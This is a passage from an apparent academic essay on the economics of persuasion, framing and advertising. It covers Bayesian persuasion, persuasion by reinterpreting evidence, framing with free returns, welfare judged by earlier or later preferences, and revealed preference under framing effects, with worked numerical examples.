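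Next, each model rewrote the text over many rounds. After each round, GPT-5.2 estimated the new prior, a language model scored the text for accuracy, and a conventional program calculated the best discounts. Both models improved on Patagonia's text, Claude by more, but GPT-5.2 judged these improvements, not shoppers. The comparison with people covered only one text, and they were guessing what a style-conscious shopper would think. The experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that the new slogans would sell more jackets.

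Dütting and colleagues say that research on framing supports modeling it as a change in people's beliefs rather than in how they perceive payoffs. They rely largely on the finding by Ellingsen and colleagues that a game's name changes what players expect of each other. This finding is weak support for a model of slogans, because someone buying a jacket has no other player to predict. They also cite the disease problem, but both versions of it state the probabilities outright.

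### A new reading of old evidence

A persuader may also leave the facts alone and offer a new interpretation of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If the investor assumes that one unknown success rate governs all five, and initially considers every rate equally likely, she gives the sixth company a 57 percent chance of success. The entrepreneur tells her that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, her estimate rises to 80 percent.

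In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the investor accepts a proposed reading if it makes the known facts at least as probable as her own reading does. The record of two failures and then three successes had a probability of 1.7 percent under her reading and 8.3 percent under the entrepreneur's. She therefore accepts his, even though they stipulate that hers is true. Random data are especially easy to exploit, because a story built around a chance pattern will often fit them better than the truth does.

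The need to fit the facts also limits the persuader. Suppose a client thinks that 20 percent of mutual funds are good and that 35 percent of all funds had high returns last year. If a broker claims that only good funds have high returns, he implies that at most 20 percent of funds had them, so the client rejects the claim. He can raise her estimate of the chance that a fund with high returns is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. In general, a new interpretation of the evidence can raise her belief no higher than her prior divided by the probability she already gave to the evidence.

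This limit is weak in the judge's case. She gives a "guilty" report a probability of 0.6, so no new reading can raise her belief above 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, where it already stands. But an "innocent" report has a probability of only 0.4, so the limit is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The prosecutor could tell her that the laboratory gives this report to every guilty defendant and to one innocent defendant in seven. This reading fits as well as the true one, and if she accepts it, she convicts everyone. Her posteriors then average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, twice her prior.

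This argument cannot mislead a judge in Bayesian persuasion, because she knows the investigation's error rates. The receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory does not know them, and she does not account for the persuader choosing his story after seeing the evidence. How much he can harm her depends on which stories she is willing to consider. Competition pushes rival persuaders towards stories that fit the evidence very well. Such stories make the evidence unsurprising, so it moves her little from her prior.

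Schwartzstein and Sunderam trace part of their idea to a 2008 paper on coarse thinking by Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer. In that paper, one way to persuade people is to favorably frame something they already know about a product. Coarse thinkers put different situations in the same category and carry conclusions from one to another. For example, after reading the slogan about silk in a bottle, a shopper might expect the shampoo to leave her hair soft. That expectation would also be a mistaken belief rather than a new taste.

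Concavification works only if the receiver's mistakes in updating are predictable enough, and de Clippel and Zhang give a test for which mistakes qualify. If the probability of a message is multiplied by the same factor in every state, the correct posterior stays the same, and the receiver's own posterior must stay the same too. Neglecting base rates passes this test, as does reacting too much or too little to evidence. If the judge treats each report as two independent reports, the prosecutor can get 76 percent of defendants convicted. If she moves only 80 percent of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can get 55 percent convicted.

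Someone who treats correlated reports as independent fails the test because her error depends on how the reports overlap. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver also fails it, because a rarer message leaves more room for reinterpretation. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that, when two mistakes pass the test and distort the posterior in different reversible ways, neither makes the receiver easier to persuade in every problem. A biased receiver may therefore be easier to persuade than a Bayesian in one problem and harder in another.

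*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a related model in which the receiver takes the sender's forecasts at face value, and the sender may misstate them as long as their average error stays within a budget. With a budget of two percentage points, the prosecutor could tell the judge that 64 of every 100 defendants each have a 50 percent chance of being guilty, when the true figure is 47 percent, and the judge would convict all 64.

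### Evidence that changes a person's caution

Liu measures a receiver's caution by average value-at-risk, the average of some worst share of the possible losses. A manager who counts all the possible losses judges a risk by its ordinary average. The smaller the worst share she counts, the more cautious she is.

Suppose she counts the worst two-thirds. In state A she will lose either 52 or 28, in state B either 60 or 0, and all four outcomes are equally likely. The worst two-thirds consist of 60, 52 and two-thirds of the chance of losing 28, and their average is 49. Liu requires her later judgements to be consistent with this one, so when she learns the state, she goes on counting the same outcomes. In state A, they make up the worst five-sixths of what can happen. In state B, only the loss of 60 counts, which is the worst half. In Liu's notation,

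1 − α_t = (1 − α) × Z_t,

where 1 − α is the share she counted at first, 1 − α_t is the share she counts in state t, and the weights Z_t average 1. Here Z is 1.25 in state A and 0.75 in state B.

A message sent before she learns the state changes the probability she assigns to it, and so changes which outcomes are among the worst two-thirds. If a message had convinced her that the state was B, she would count the worst two-thirds of B's outcomes and value the risk at 45, compared with 60 if she had thought A and B equally likely.

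This is not quite a change of fundamental preference. The manager's original attitude and Bayesian beliefs determine every later attitude, so she could have written down the whole plan in advance, and she always prefers a smaller certain loss to a larger one. But under this plan her present preferences depend on her past beliefs, whereas the commuter with the umbrella no longer cares how likely rain had seemed once it is raining. When someone offers to take over B's risk for 50, Liu's manager accepts if she had thought the states equally likely and refuses if she had been sure of B, although she knows the same facts in both cases.

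A sender can exploit this dependence, as Liu shows with reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. Suppose risky and calm years are equally likely, and claims follow the exponential distribution that Liu assumes, averaging $1 million in a risky year and $500,000 in a calm one. The reinsurer charges 25 percent more than the claims it expects to pay. The insurer's manager starts by counting the worst 75 percent of outcomes. She learns which kind of year it is before she buys, and she buys only if she is then counting less than the worst 80 percent. With no forecast, she counts the worst 82 percent in a risky year and the worst 68 percent in a calm one, so she buys only in calm years, and the reinsurer's average profit is $50,000.

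Now the reinsurer commits to a forecast that will put the chance of a risky year at either 70 percent or zero. If the forecast is 70 percent, the buyer counts just under 80 percent in a risky year and 64 percent in a calm one, and buys in both. If it is zero, she knows the year will be calm, counts 75 percent and buys. The reinsurer's average profit triples to $150,000, even though the buyer learns nothing from the forecast that she won't know by the time she buys. Liu proves that no forecast can help the reinsurer if the buyer would have bought in both kinds of year anyway.

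Liu cites evidence that people's attitudes to risk are unstable, but the evidence does not show that those attitudes change according to this rule. The consistency requirement is an assumption about how a careful manager would behave.

### A frame that wears off

In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) model a frame that changes the buyer's valuation itself. Flattering presentation in the shop makes him willing to pay more for extra quality. The effect fades at home, and he returns anything worth less to him than he paid. Salant and Siegel assume the effect is temporary because buyers encounter the frame only in the shop and, according to leading theories of cognition, rare and irrelevant influences fade quickly.

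Free returns can make a frame worthless to the seller. Suppose each unit of quality is worth $10 to a buyer, a frame makes it seem worth $12, and a product with x units costs x²/2 dollars to make. Without the frame, the seller's best offer is 10 units for $100, which earns him $50. If returns were impossible, he would use the frame to sell 12 units for $144 and earn $72, and the buyer would have a product worth $120 to him. When returns are free, the buyer sends that product back. He keeps nothing priced above $10 a unit, so the seller can't earn more than $50 with or without the frame. A buyer who foresees that he won't be able to resist the frame can get the same protection by staying out of the shop.

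Framing becomes profitable again when the frame only has to move buyers from one acceptable option to another. Regulators sometimes require a cable company to offer a cheap basic package. Suppose the company must offer 4 units of quality for $20, which gives the buyer a gain of $20. Without a frame, the company can compete with that offer only by selling 10 units for $80, so the rule moves $20 from the company to the buyer without reducing the total gain. With the frame, it can sell 12 units for $116. This looks as good as the basic package in the shop, and at home it is still worth $4 more than its price, so the buyer keeps it. The buyer's gain falls from $20 to $4, and the total gain falls from $50 to $48 because the last two units cost more than they are worth. A stronger frame that made each unit seem worth $15 would let the company charge $100 for 10 units and take back the full $20.

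When buyers differ in how much they value quality, framing can raise or lower total welfare, which Salant and Siegel measure by what products are worth to buyers without the frame. Suppose a seller can produce up to 10 units of quality at no cost, and each unit is worth $8 to high-value buyers and $4 to low-value buyers. The seller cannot tell them apart, and the frame adds $4 to the value of each unit for everyone in the shop.

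| Per 100 buyers | Profit without frame | Profit with frame | Welfare without frame | Welfare with frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 high-value, 20 low-value | $6,400 | $6,800 | $6,400 | $6,800 |
| 40 high-value, 60 low-value | $4,000 | $4,400 | $5,600 | $4,400 |

With few low-value buyers and no frame, the seller serves only the high-value buyers, at $80 each, because they would switch to a cheap basic product if he offered one. The frame makes the expensive product look so much better that he can also sell 5 units for $20 to the low-value buyers, who would otherwise get nothing. With many low-value buyers and no frame, he sells 10 units to everyone for $40. The frame lets him charge high-value buyers $80 and sell low-value buyers only 5 units, so welfare falls. Whenever he uses the frame, the seller takes the entire gain from trade.

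A stronger frame is not always better for the seller. If it is too strong, low-value buyers will choose the expensive product and then return it. To prevent this, he may have to make the basic product so cheap or so good that he would earn more without a frame. Where he can raise quality beyond the efficient level, he also tends to do so for the expensive product, which offsets part of any welfare gain.

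### When the change lasts

Returns protect the buyer only because his old valuation comes back. If the frame permanently raised the value he put on quality from $10 to $12 a unit, he would keep the 12 units he bought for $144 and see nothing wrong with the price. Some choices, such as votes, can't be undone. Nothing like a refund is available in the judge example either, where a speech changes the judge's utility function by permanently raising the value of convicting the guilty.

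Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1993 work on advertising as an example of persuasion that acts directly on preferences. Becker and Murphy treat an advertisement as a good that makes the advertised product more enjoyable. This lets a message raise the value of a product without informing anyone, but a single fixed utility function still covers both the product and the advertisement. The models therefore differ both in what the message moves and in what limits the sender:

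| Model | What the message moves | Receiver's utility function | What limits the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | The prior, then the posterior | Fixed | Which priors a slogan can produce |
| Schwartzstein and Sunderam | The reading of known facts | Fixed | The new reading must fit as well as the old |
| De Clippel and Zhang | A posterior that the receiver distorts | Fixed | Correct posteriors must average to the prior |
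| Feng and Tang | Forecasts taken at face value | Fixed | The budget for error |
| Liu | Beliefs and, through them, caution | Risk attitude revised by a fixed rule | Posteriors must average to the prior |
| Salant and Siegel | Valuation in the shop | Changes, then reverts | Free returns |
| The judge who hears a speech | The value of convicting the guilty | Changes for good | How far a speech can move that value |

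## Should welfare be judged by the preferences held before the message or after it?

The prosecutor's speech and the investigation he designs to suit it leave the judge worse off by her original utility function but do her no harm by her new one. Welfare economics usually compares outcomes by one fixed set of preferences, so it has no ready answer when a message changes those preferences.

Economists have argued about this mostly in connection with advertising, and the dispute has affected antitrust enforcement. Woodcock recalls in the *Yale Law Journal* that from the 1950s to the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission brought antitrust cases against Procter & Gamble, Kellogg and other large advertisers. The agency believed that advertising could lead people to buy things they did not really want.

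### Too much advertising by either standard

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, looked for a conclusion that would hold whichever tastes were used to judge welfare. They assumed that advertising changes tastes and that a monopolist who advertises more also charges more. Unsurprisingly, such advertising can look wasteful by the tastes people had before it. But they argued that a monopolist advertises too much even by the tastes the advertising creates, and even if its profits count as part of social welfare.

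Suppose a firm makes sauce at no cost and sells it to one buyer, who buys 10 − P jars at a price of P dollars. The firm's best price is $5, at which it sells 5 jars and earns $25. An $8 campaign then raises her demand to 12 − P. The firm now charges $6, sells 6 jars and earns $36, or $28 after paying for the campaign, which is $3 more than before.

The campaign has led the buyer to consume one more jar. That jar is worth $4.50 by her earlier tastes and $6.50 by her later ones. Both values are less than the $8 the firm spent to supply it. The campaign is still profitable because the firm also collects an extra dollar on each of the five jars she would have bought anyway. That $5 is only a transfer from her to the firm.

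Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sets out the general argument. For a small increase in advertising,

change in welfare ≈ ΔΠ − Q·ΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in profit, Q is the quantity already sold and ΔP is the rise in price. The formula is the same for both sets of tastes, because they disagree only about the value of the extra units. When the increase in advertising is small, there are few extra units and the disagreement about each is slight. At the most profitable level of advertising, a small cut costs the firm almost nothing, so ΔΠ is close to zero. But the cut lowers the price, so welfare rises by about Q·ΔP.

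The argument assumes that advertising raises prices, for which Bagwell finds mixed evidence. Dixit and Norman found the conclusion stronger when several firms compete, since some of each firm's advertising only takes customers from its rivals.

### The jars she would have bought anyway

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman had ignored any benefit from the advertising itself. If the campaign gives the sauce prestige, the buyer may enjoy all six jars more, including the five she would have bought anyway. On this view, we should use her earlier tastes to value her situation without the campaign and her later tastes to value her situation with it, as if the firm had improved the sauce.

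| | Earlier tastes throughout | Later tastes throughout | Earlier tastes before, later tastes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain without the campaign | $12.50 | $22.50 | $12.50 |
| Buyer's gain with the campaign | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Change for the buyer | −$6.50 | −$4.50 | +$5.50 |
| Change in profit | +$3.00 | +$3.00 | +$3.00 |
| Change in welfare | −$3.50 | −$1.50 | +$8.50 |

The last column includes a $10 gain from the campaign, which is $2 of extra enjoyment on each of the first five jars. Dixit and Norman leave out this gain because, judged by any one set of tastes, those jars are worth the same before and after the campaign.

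In their reply, Dixit and Norman (1979) accepted that the dispute was about whether people have preferences for advertising itself or whether advertising only shifts their preferences for goods. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) reports that Dixit and Norman added that some people would probably choose the first view once they saw what followed from the second. The reply did not settle the dispute. The last column is legitimate only if a dollar of enjoyment means the same under both sets of tastes. That is plausible if the buyer's underlying utility function never changed, but much less plausible if the campaign replaced it.

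Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found that Dixit and Norman's argument can fail when there is more than one consumer, even for someone who accepts later tastes as the standard. Suppose a gallery sells prints that cost $5 to make. Ann would pay $6 for one and Ben would pay nothing, so the gallery charges $6 and sells a print to Ann. A $3 campaign then makes Ben willing to pay $10 but doesn't change Ann's taste. The gallery raises its price to $10 and sells a print to Ben instead.

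The gallery still sells one print, so Dixit and Norman's method includes no benefit from extra output and counts the $3 as waste. But judged by tastes after the campaign, the print has gone from someone who values it at $6 to someone who values it at $10, a gain of $4. The method leaves out this gain because it treats the print as already belonging, before the campaign, to whoever would value it most afterward.

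Counting advertising's direct effect on utility can make advertising look worse. Alston and colleagues included this effect when they studied meat advertising in Australia. Goddard (1996), in a discussion of *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, reports that their estimate of consumers' losses was more than ten times the estimate from Dixit and Norman's method. The difference turned an overall benefit to society into a loss.

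### Advertisements as goods or bads

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid the choice between two sets of tastes by assuming only one. A person has a stable utility function U(x, A, z), where x is the advertised product, A is the advertising she sees and z is everything else. The product and its advertising are complements, so more of one makes the other more desirable at the margin. Murphy, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, compares them to popcorn and films. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but nobody concludes that films change people's tastes.

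Advertising can raise demand for a product while making people worse off. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $60 and would give a woman $50 of enjoyment, so she doesn't buy them. She then sees an advertisement that makes her feel shabby. The feeling is as bad as losing $20 if she has no new shoes and as bad as losing $5 if she has them. She now buys the shoes, because buying them leaves her $15 worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement (50 − 60 − 5 = −15), and not buying them would leave her $20 worse off.

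Becker and Murphy class an advertisement as a good if people would pay to watch it, and as a bad if they would have to receive something in return for watching. The woman would have paid up to $15 to avoid this one, so for her it is a bad. Becker and Murphy think that many radio and television advertisements are bads, and that broadcasters compensate the audience with programmes.

The economist John Quiggin argues that by this test most of what people think of as advertising is a bad rather than a good. He concludes that the theory mostly supports John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Becker and George Stigler had supposedly refuted. An advertisement that makes people discontented with their possessions can be as effective at selling a product as one that makes the product more glamorous. By this reasoning, billboards are worse than television advertisements because they take people's attention without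 giving them a programme in return. Quiggin suggests taxing billboards at rates comparable to what television stations charge for advertising.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, came close to running the test. Facebook shows no advertisements in the main feed to a random 0.5 percent of its users. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users, some with advertisements and some without, a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. The median user with advertisements would have accepted $31.04, and the median user without them $31.95. This difference is not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a difference above $3.18. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and a fifth did so during the research.

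The result suggests that advertisements in the feed make Facebook neither much better nor much worse to use, perhaps because the products people discover make up for the annoyance. It doesn't show whether the advertisements changed what users want to buy, or whether such a change would be good for them.

That limitation applies to the test in general, because an advertisement that changes what someone enjoys may also change her answer to the test. Before seeing the advertisement, she might pay $2 to avoid it, and afterward she might pay $1 to see it again. Becker and Murphy could include her history of exposure in the utility function, and the function would then predict both answers correctly. But it would do so by including the change in her tastes, and an economist would still have to decide which answer should count.

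### Earlier preferences

One proposal is to choose the benchmark according to the kind of message. In the chapter *Advertising and Welfare* of their textbook, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) recommend judging welfare by the tastes people held before an advertisement if it is purely persuasive, and by the tastes they hold afterward if it is informative. If an advertisement teaches someone that broccoli is healthy, her later preferences are the better guide, because broccoli was good for her before she knew it. This is reasonable when a message only corrects a belief, but for a message that changes tastes, the proposal amounts to using earlier preferences.

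If welfare is judged by the receiver's earlier preferences, a sender cannot raise measured welfare just by changing what the receiver wants. But this standard also counts much education as harmful. Suppose a girl prefers drawing to mathematics and has no wish to become someone who likes mathematics. After a year of lessons, she comes to love the subject and chooses it over drawing. By her earlier preferences, every hour she now spends on mathematics instead of drawing is a loss, so she would have been better off if the lessons had not changed what she liked.

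Earlier preferences may also be the product of deprivation. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has stopped wanting a thing because she could not have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared some people to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village with no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it differently. They then began to demand clean water and electricity. Some of this was a change of belief, because they had not known that they were malnourished. But to the extent that the programme gave them new wants, anyone judging it by their earlier preferences would count the discontent against it and give it little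 credit for the water.

Some preferences that fit a person's circumstances should still count. Someone who loses the use of her legs may come to value things she once overlooked, and we need not treat her new values as a sign that something is wrong. Elster made an exception for people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. He therefore judged a preference partly by how it arose, which isn't possible under a rule based only on when the preference was held.

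### Later preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. Under the test they proposed, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterward, given full information, time to reflect and freedom from bias. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) develops an objection to this test that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had raised.

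Their objection concerns what Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's core values. In Paul's account, a person often can't know in advance what such an experience will be like, and so can't work out how much she will value it. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who prefers to remain childless because he values his friends and his voluntary work. He knows from talking to parents that if he adopted a child, he would come to love it and prefer being a parent. If a government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterward, so the nudge passes the test. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong, because the government steered him towards an end he did not have and changed his ends in the process.

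Another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, makes the problem clearer. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not exchange him for the one she might have had. She will then be glad she did not wait, but this future gladness is a poor reason for her to conceive now.

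Asking people what they would prefer under ideal conditions does not help, because reflection and full information will not remove a new value if nothing is wrong with the person's reasoning. Judging welfare by later preferences therefore means approving any conditioning that works well enough. A campaign that persuaded the women in Nussbaum's village to be content with dirty water would pass this test. So would a seller whose flattering frame never wore off, although free returns would have exposed him if the frame had faded once buyers got home.

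### Agreement between the two

A more cautious rule counts a message as good or bad only when earlier and later preferences agree. The $8 sauce campaign, for example, reduces welfare by both sets of preferences. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* gives another example, in which two groups trade a fixed stock of two goods. The sellers use up part of their stock on promotion, which changes the buyers' tastes and gets the sellers a better price. In the case Steedman draws, the sellers end up with more of both goods, so the buyers end up with less of both. The buyers are worse off by any preferences under which more of each good is better.

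But a small change in the numbers can stop the rule from giving an answer. If the sauce campaign had cost $5 instead of $8, welfare would have fallen by $0.50 under the buyer's earlier tastes and risen by $1.50 under her later ones. The rule also gives no answer for the adoption or the mathematics lessons. Messages that change preferences are the most likely to produce such conflicts between earlier and later preferences. If a policymaker treats the lack of an answer as a reason not to act, they will reject every message that lowers welfare under the earlier preferences, and the objection about education will apply again.

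Pettigrew considers judging a nudge by people's preferences both before and after it, and concludes that this also fails. One reason to doubt the rule is that it ignores how strong those preferences are. Suppose a heavy drinker would slightly prefer to keep drinking before the nudge, but would be overwhelmingly glad afterward to have stopped. The rule treats this case the same as one in which he would hate to stop and be mildly pleased afterward.

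Steedman points out a further difficulty when one set of preferences rests on false beliefs. If well-informed preferences slightly favour one situation and ill-informed preferences strongly favour the other, it is not obvious whether the ill-informed ones should count at all, or how to combine the two.

### Averaging over past and future selves

Pettigrew wrote a book about such choices after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) summarises the book's proposal, which treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and may value different things. Under this proposal, the self making a decision should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. When a person considers adopting, the average includes the future selves who would exist after the adoption.

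Suppose the man's present self gives childlessness a utility of 10 and parenthood 4. If he adopts, his future self will give parenthood 14. If he doesn't, his future self will still give childlessness 10. With a weight of c on his present self and 1 − c on his future self, and leaving past selves aside, the averages are

- adopting: 4c + 14(1 − c) = 14 − 10c
- remaining childless: 10c + 10(1 − c) = 10

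Adopting is better if c, the weight he gives his present self, is below 0.4. If he weights the two selves equally, adopting scores 9 and he should remain childless. If c is 0.3, adopting scores 11 and he should adopt.

This method uses the strength of preferences and almost always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the weights. Pettigrew acknowledges the question of how to set them, including whether the present self should count for more than the others. Asking the man which preferences he would prefer to have may not settle the matter because, as Pettigrew points out, these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones. He may now prefer to be someone who puts friends first but, once he is a parent, prefer to be someone who puts his child first.

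The calculation also assumes that the parent's utility of 14 and the childless man's utility of 10 are on the same scale. And a sender who can influence the future self can influence the average. Suppose a campaign makes new parents so devoted that they give parenthood a utility of 24. Adopting is then better for any c below 0.7. The more intensely a message attaches people to what the sender wants, the higher it scores under this method. One could give less weight to a self that a manipulative message produced, but that requires a way to tell which messages are manipulative.

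### Judging how the preference arose

Steedman cites the economist McPherson, who argued in 1987 that when preferences can differ, we should ask how they came about as well as what they are. By this standard, a message might be acceptable if the receiver agreed to hear it, the sender was open about what he was doing, and the message gave her reasons she could assess.

The philosopher Roger Crisp used such a standard in 1987 to criticise advertising. According to Steedman, Crisp insisted that many people have, and everyone ought to have, a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. People who attend a sermon or a play may be glad if it persuades them, but Crisp argued that persuasive advertising overrides consumers' autonomy and treats them merely as a means. Steedman replies that not all consumers are innocent dupes, though some are easier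 to sway than others, and asks whose susceptibility should set the standard.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their definitions can classify the prosecutor's speech differently. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By that definition, a speech in open court by a known advocate is probably not manipulative. Cass Sunstein has proposed that an influence is manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The answer then depends on whether the speech invites the judge to consider what victims are owed or only upsets her. For Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator himself considers appropriate. The speech is then manipulative if the prosecutor thinks the suffering of other victims should not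 influence this verdict, but not if he sincerely believes it should.

Consent is also hard to apply, because a person can agree to hear a message without knowing that it will change her values. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, she may be unable to learn beforehand what she is agreeing to. Consent given afterward reflects the changed values, so it has the same defect as later preferences. As a partial remedy, Pettigrew suggests asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice they made. A person who wants to direct her own life may be glad of the choice but resent the nudge.

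Even a clear and fair test of process would not establish which outcome is better for the receiver. Suppose a hospital and a bank both recruit the same graduate, each openly and with good arguments, and each would bring him to love the work it offers. Both campaigns pass the test, whichever career would be better for him. A message can also fail the test and still do its receiver a great deal of good. If a doctor secretly conditions a smoker to find cigarettes disgusting, the doctor has wronged him. But if the smoker had long wanted to quit and lives ten years longer, he is better off by both his old preferences and his new ones.

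## Can preferences be recovered from choices that vary with the frame?

To judge welfare by a person's earlier or later preferences, an economist first has to know them. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. Someone who picks tea when she could have had coffee presumably prefers tea. The method breaks down when her choice depends on how the options are presented. An employee may stay in a pension plan if her employer enrols her automatically, but never join if she has to fill in a form. Taken alone, each choice would reveal a different preference.

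Some economists infer preferences only from choices that stay the same under every frame. Others try to work out how the frame distorts the choices that vary.

### Choices that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule. Option x is better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every menu that contains both options, and under every frame that the economist treats as relevant to welfare. If C(A, f) is the set of options she is willing to choose from menu A under frame f, then x is better than y when

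y is not in C(A, f) for any relevant pair (A, f) in which A contains both x and y.

The employee stays in the plan under automatic enrolment but does not join when she has to sign up. She chooses each option over the other in one of these frames, so the rule ranks neither higher. With only two options, one relevant frame that reverses the choice is enough to remove any ranking.

The rule is more useful when a frame moves choices only within limits. For example, a student might pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking about a low number and up to $56 after a high one, roughly the averages Ariely and colleagues found. At $10 she buys it in either case, so buying is better for her, and at $70 she never does, so keeping her money is better. At $30 her choice depends on the number, so the rule can't rank the two options.

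Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the relevant choices cover every finite menu, the rule never produces a cycle, in which x is better than y, y better than z and z better than x. The rule also ensures that if someone picks an option under a relevant frame, nothing else on that menu counts as better for her. Any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

That restraint makes the rule a weak check on persuasion. The prosecutor's speech lowered the judge's threshold for conviction from a 0.5 probability of guilt to 0.4. If the speech counts as a relevant frame, the rule favours conviction above 0.5 and acquittal below 0.4, but the judge would reach those verdicts with or without the speech. The rule doesn't rank the two verdicts between 0.4 and 0.5, where the speech changes her decision.

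*Beyond Revealed Preference* might still settle most everyday cases. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* tested two rules that assume no particular model of how people decide. On standard laboratory and field data, the rules usually left little doubt about what a person should get from each menu. But a sender picks frames because they reverse choices, so his messages are likely to be exceptions.

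### Which frames to leave out

The rule can rank more options if an economist treats some frames as irrelevant to welfare. If the employee stayed out of the plan only because she mistook the form for an advertisement and threw it away, her failure to sign up is poor evidence about what she wants. Once that choice is excluded, only her choice under automatic enrolment remains, and the rule ranks being in the plan above being out of it.

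Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If he turns out to be blind, the economist should trust the choice of x. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right but are not attending to it. The evidence can come from brain scans or from a simple test of what the person knew. An economist who suspects that a frame causes such mistakes, but lacks hard evidence, can check whether excluding the choices made under it changes the conclusion.

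This test does not obviously exclude the prosecutor's speech, because the judge understands both verdicts and the evidence as well after the speech as before it. Critics might also disagree about what to exclude, since one could object that the speech inflamed her and another that, in a trial without it, nobody had made her think about victims.

Asking the judge which of her choices to trust would not settle the question because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, her answer is another choice made under a frame of its own. If it conflicts with her other choices, the economist needs a reason to favour it, and asking her again leads to an endless series of choices about choices.

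### People who resist the frame

Most data sets show each person under only one frame, so an economist cannot see whose choice would have changed. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way round this for decisions with two options and two frames. Suppose 90 percent of employees enrol in a pension plan when enrolment is the default, and 50 percent enrol when they have to sign up. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the staff must divide as follows:

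| Type of employee | Share |
|---|---|
| Enrols under either default | 50% |
| Stays out under either default | 10% |
| Follows the default | 40% |

Anyone who signs up without the default's help would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment, which accounts for the 50 percent. Anyone who leaves despite automatic enrolment would not have signed up, which accounts for the 10 percent. So 60 percent choose the same way under both defaults, and 50/60, or 83 percent, of them prefer to enrol. In general, if Y₁ is the share who choose an option when the frame favours it and Y₀ the share who choose it when the frame does not, then among people who choose consistently the share who prefer it is

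Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

Goldin and Reck need four assumptions for this:

- The frame does not change which option anyone prefers.
- Which frame people get is unrelated to how they would choose, as it would be if someone assigned frames at random.
- People who choose the same option under both frames prefer that option. This fails if the same bias affects them both times, for instance if impatience keeps them out of the plan whatever the default.
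- The frame never pushes anyone the other way.

If the last assumption fails, the formula still gives a limit. Suppose 5 percent of employees are contrarians who enrol only when they have to sign up. They are counted in both the 50 percent and the 10 percent, so only 45 percent enrol under either default and 5 percent stay out under either. The correct share is 45/50, or 90 percent. Contrarians always pull the estimate towards one half, so the estimate of 83 percent would be a minimum for the correct share.

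Goldin and Reck applied the formula to a large American health-care and insurance firm that switched from voluntary to automatic enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 percent among employees hired under the old policy and 85.9 percent among those hired under the new one. They estimated that 63.2 percent of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and that 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol.

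The formula reveals nothing about the other 36.8 percent, who followed the default. Any estimate for them depends on a further assumption about how they differ from their colleagues:

| Further assumption | Followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| Followers are no keener to enrol than the rest | 0 to 77.7% | 49.1 to 77.7% |
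| Followers want the same as consistent colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within such groups, people follow the default when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The assumption that followers are no keener on enrolment than consistent choosers has some support. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent choosers, the higher earners were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The method also seems to pick up real interests. The employer's contributions became the employee's own only after two years, and the groups who preferred to stay out were mostly those whose members tended to leave the job before then. But young, low-paid employees might also have stayed out because they were impatient, and the formula would count that as a preference.

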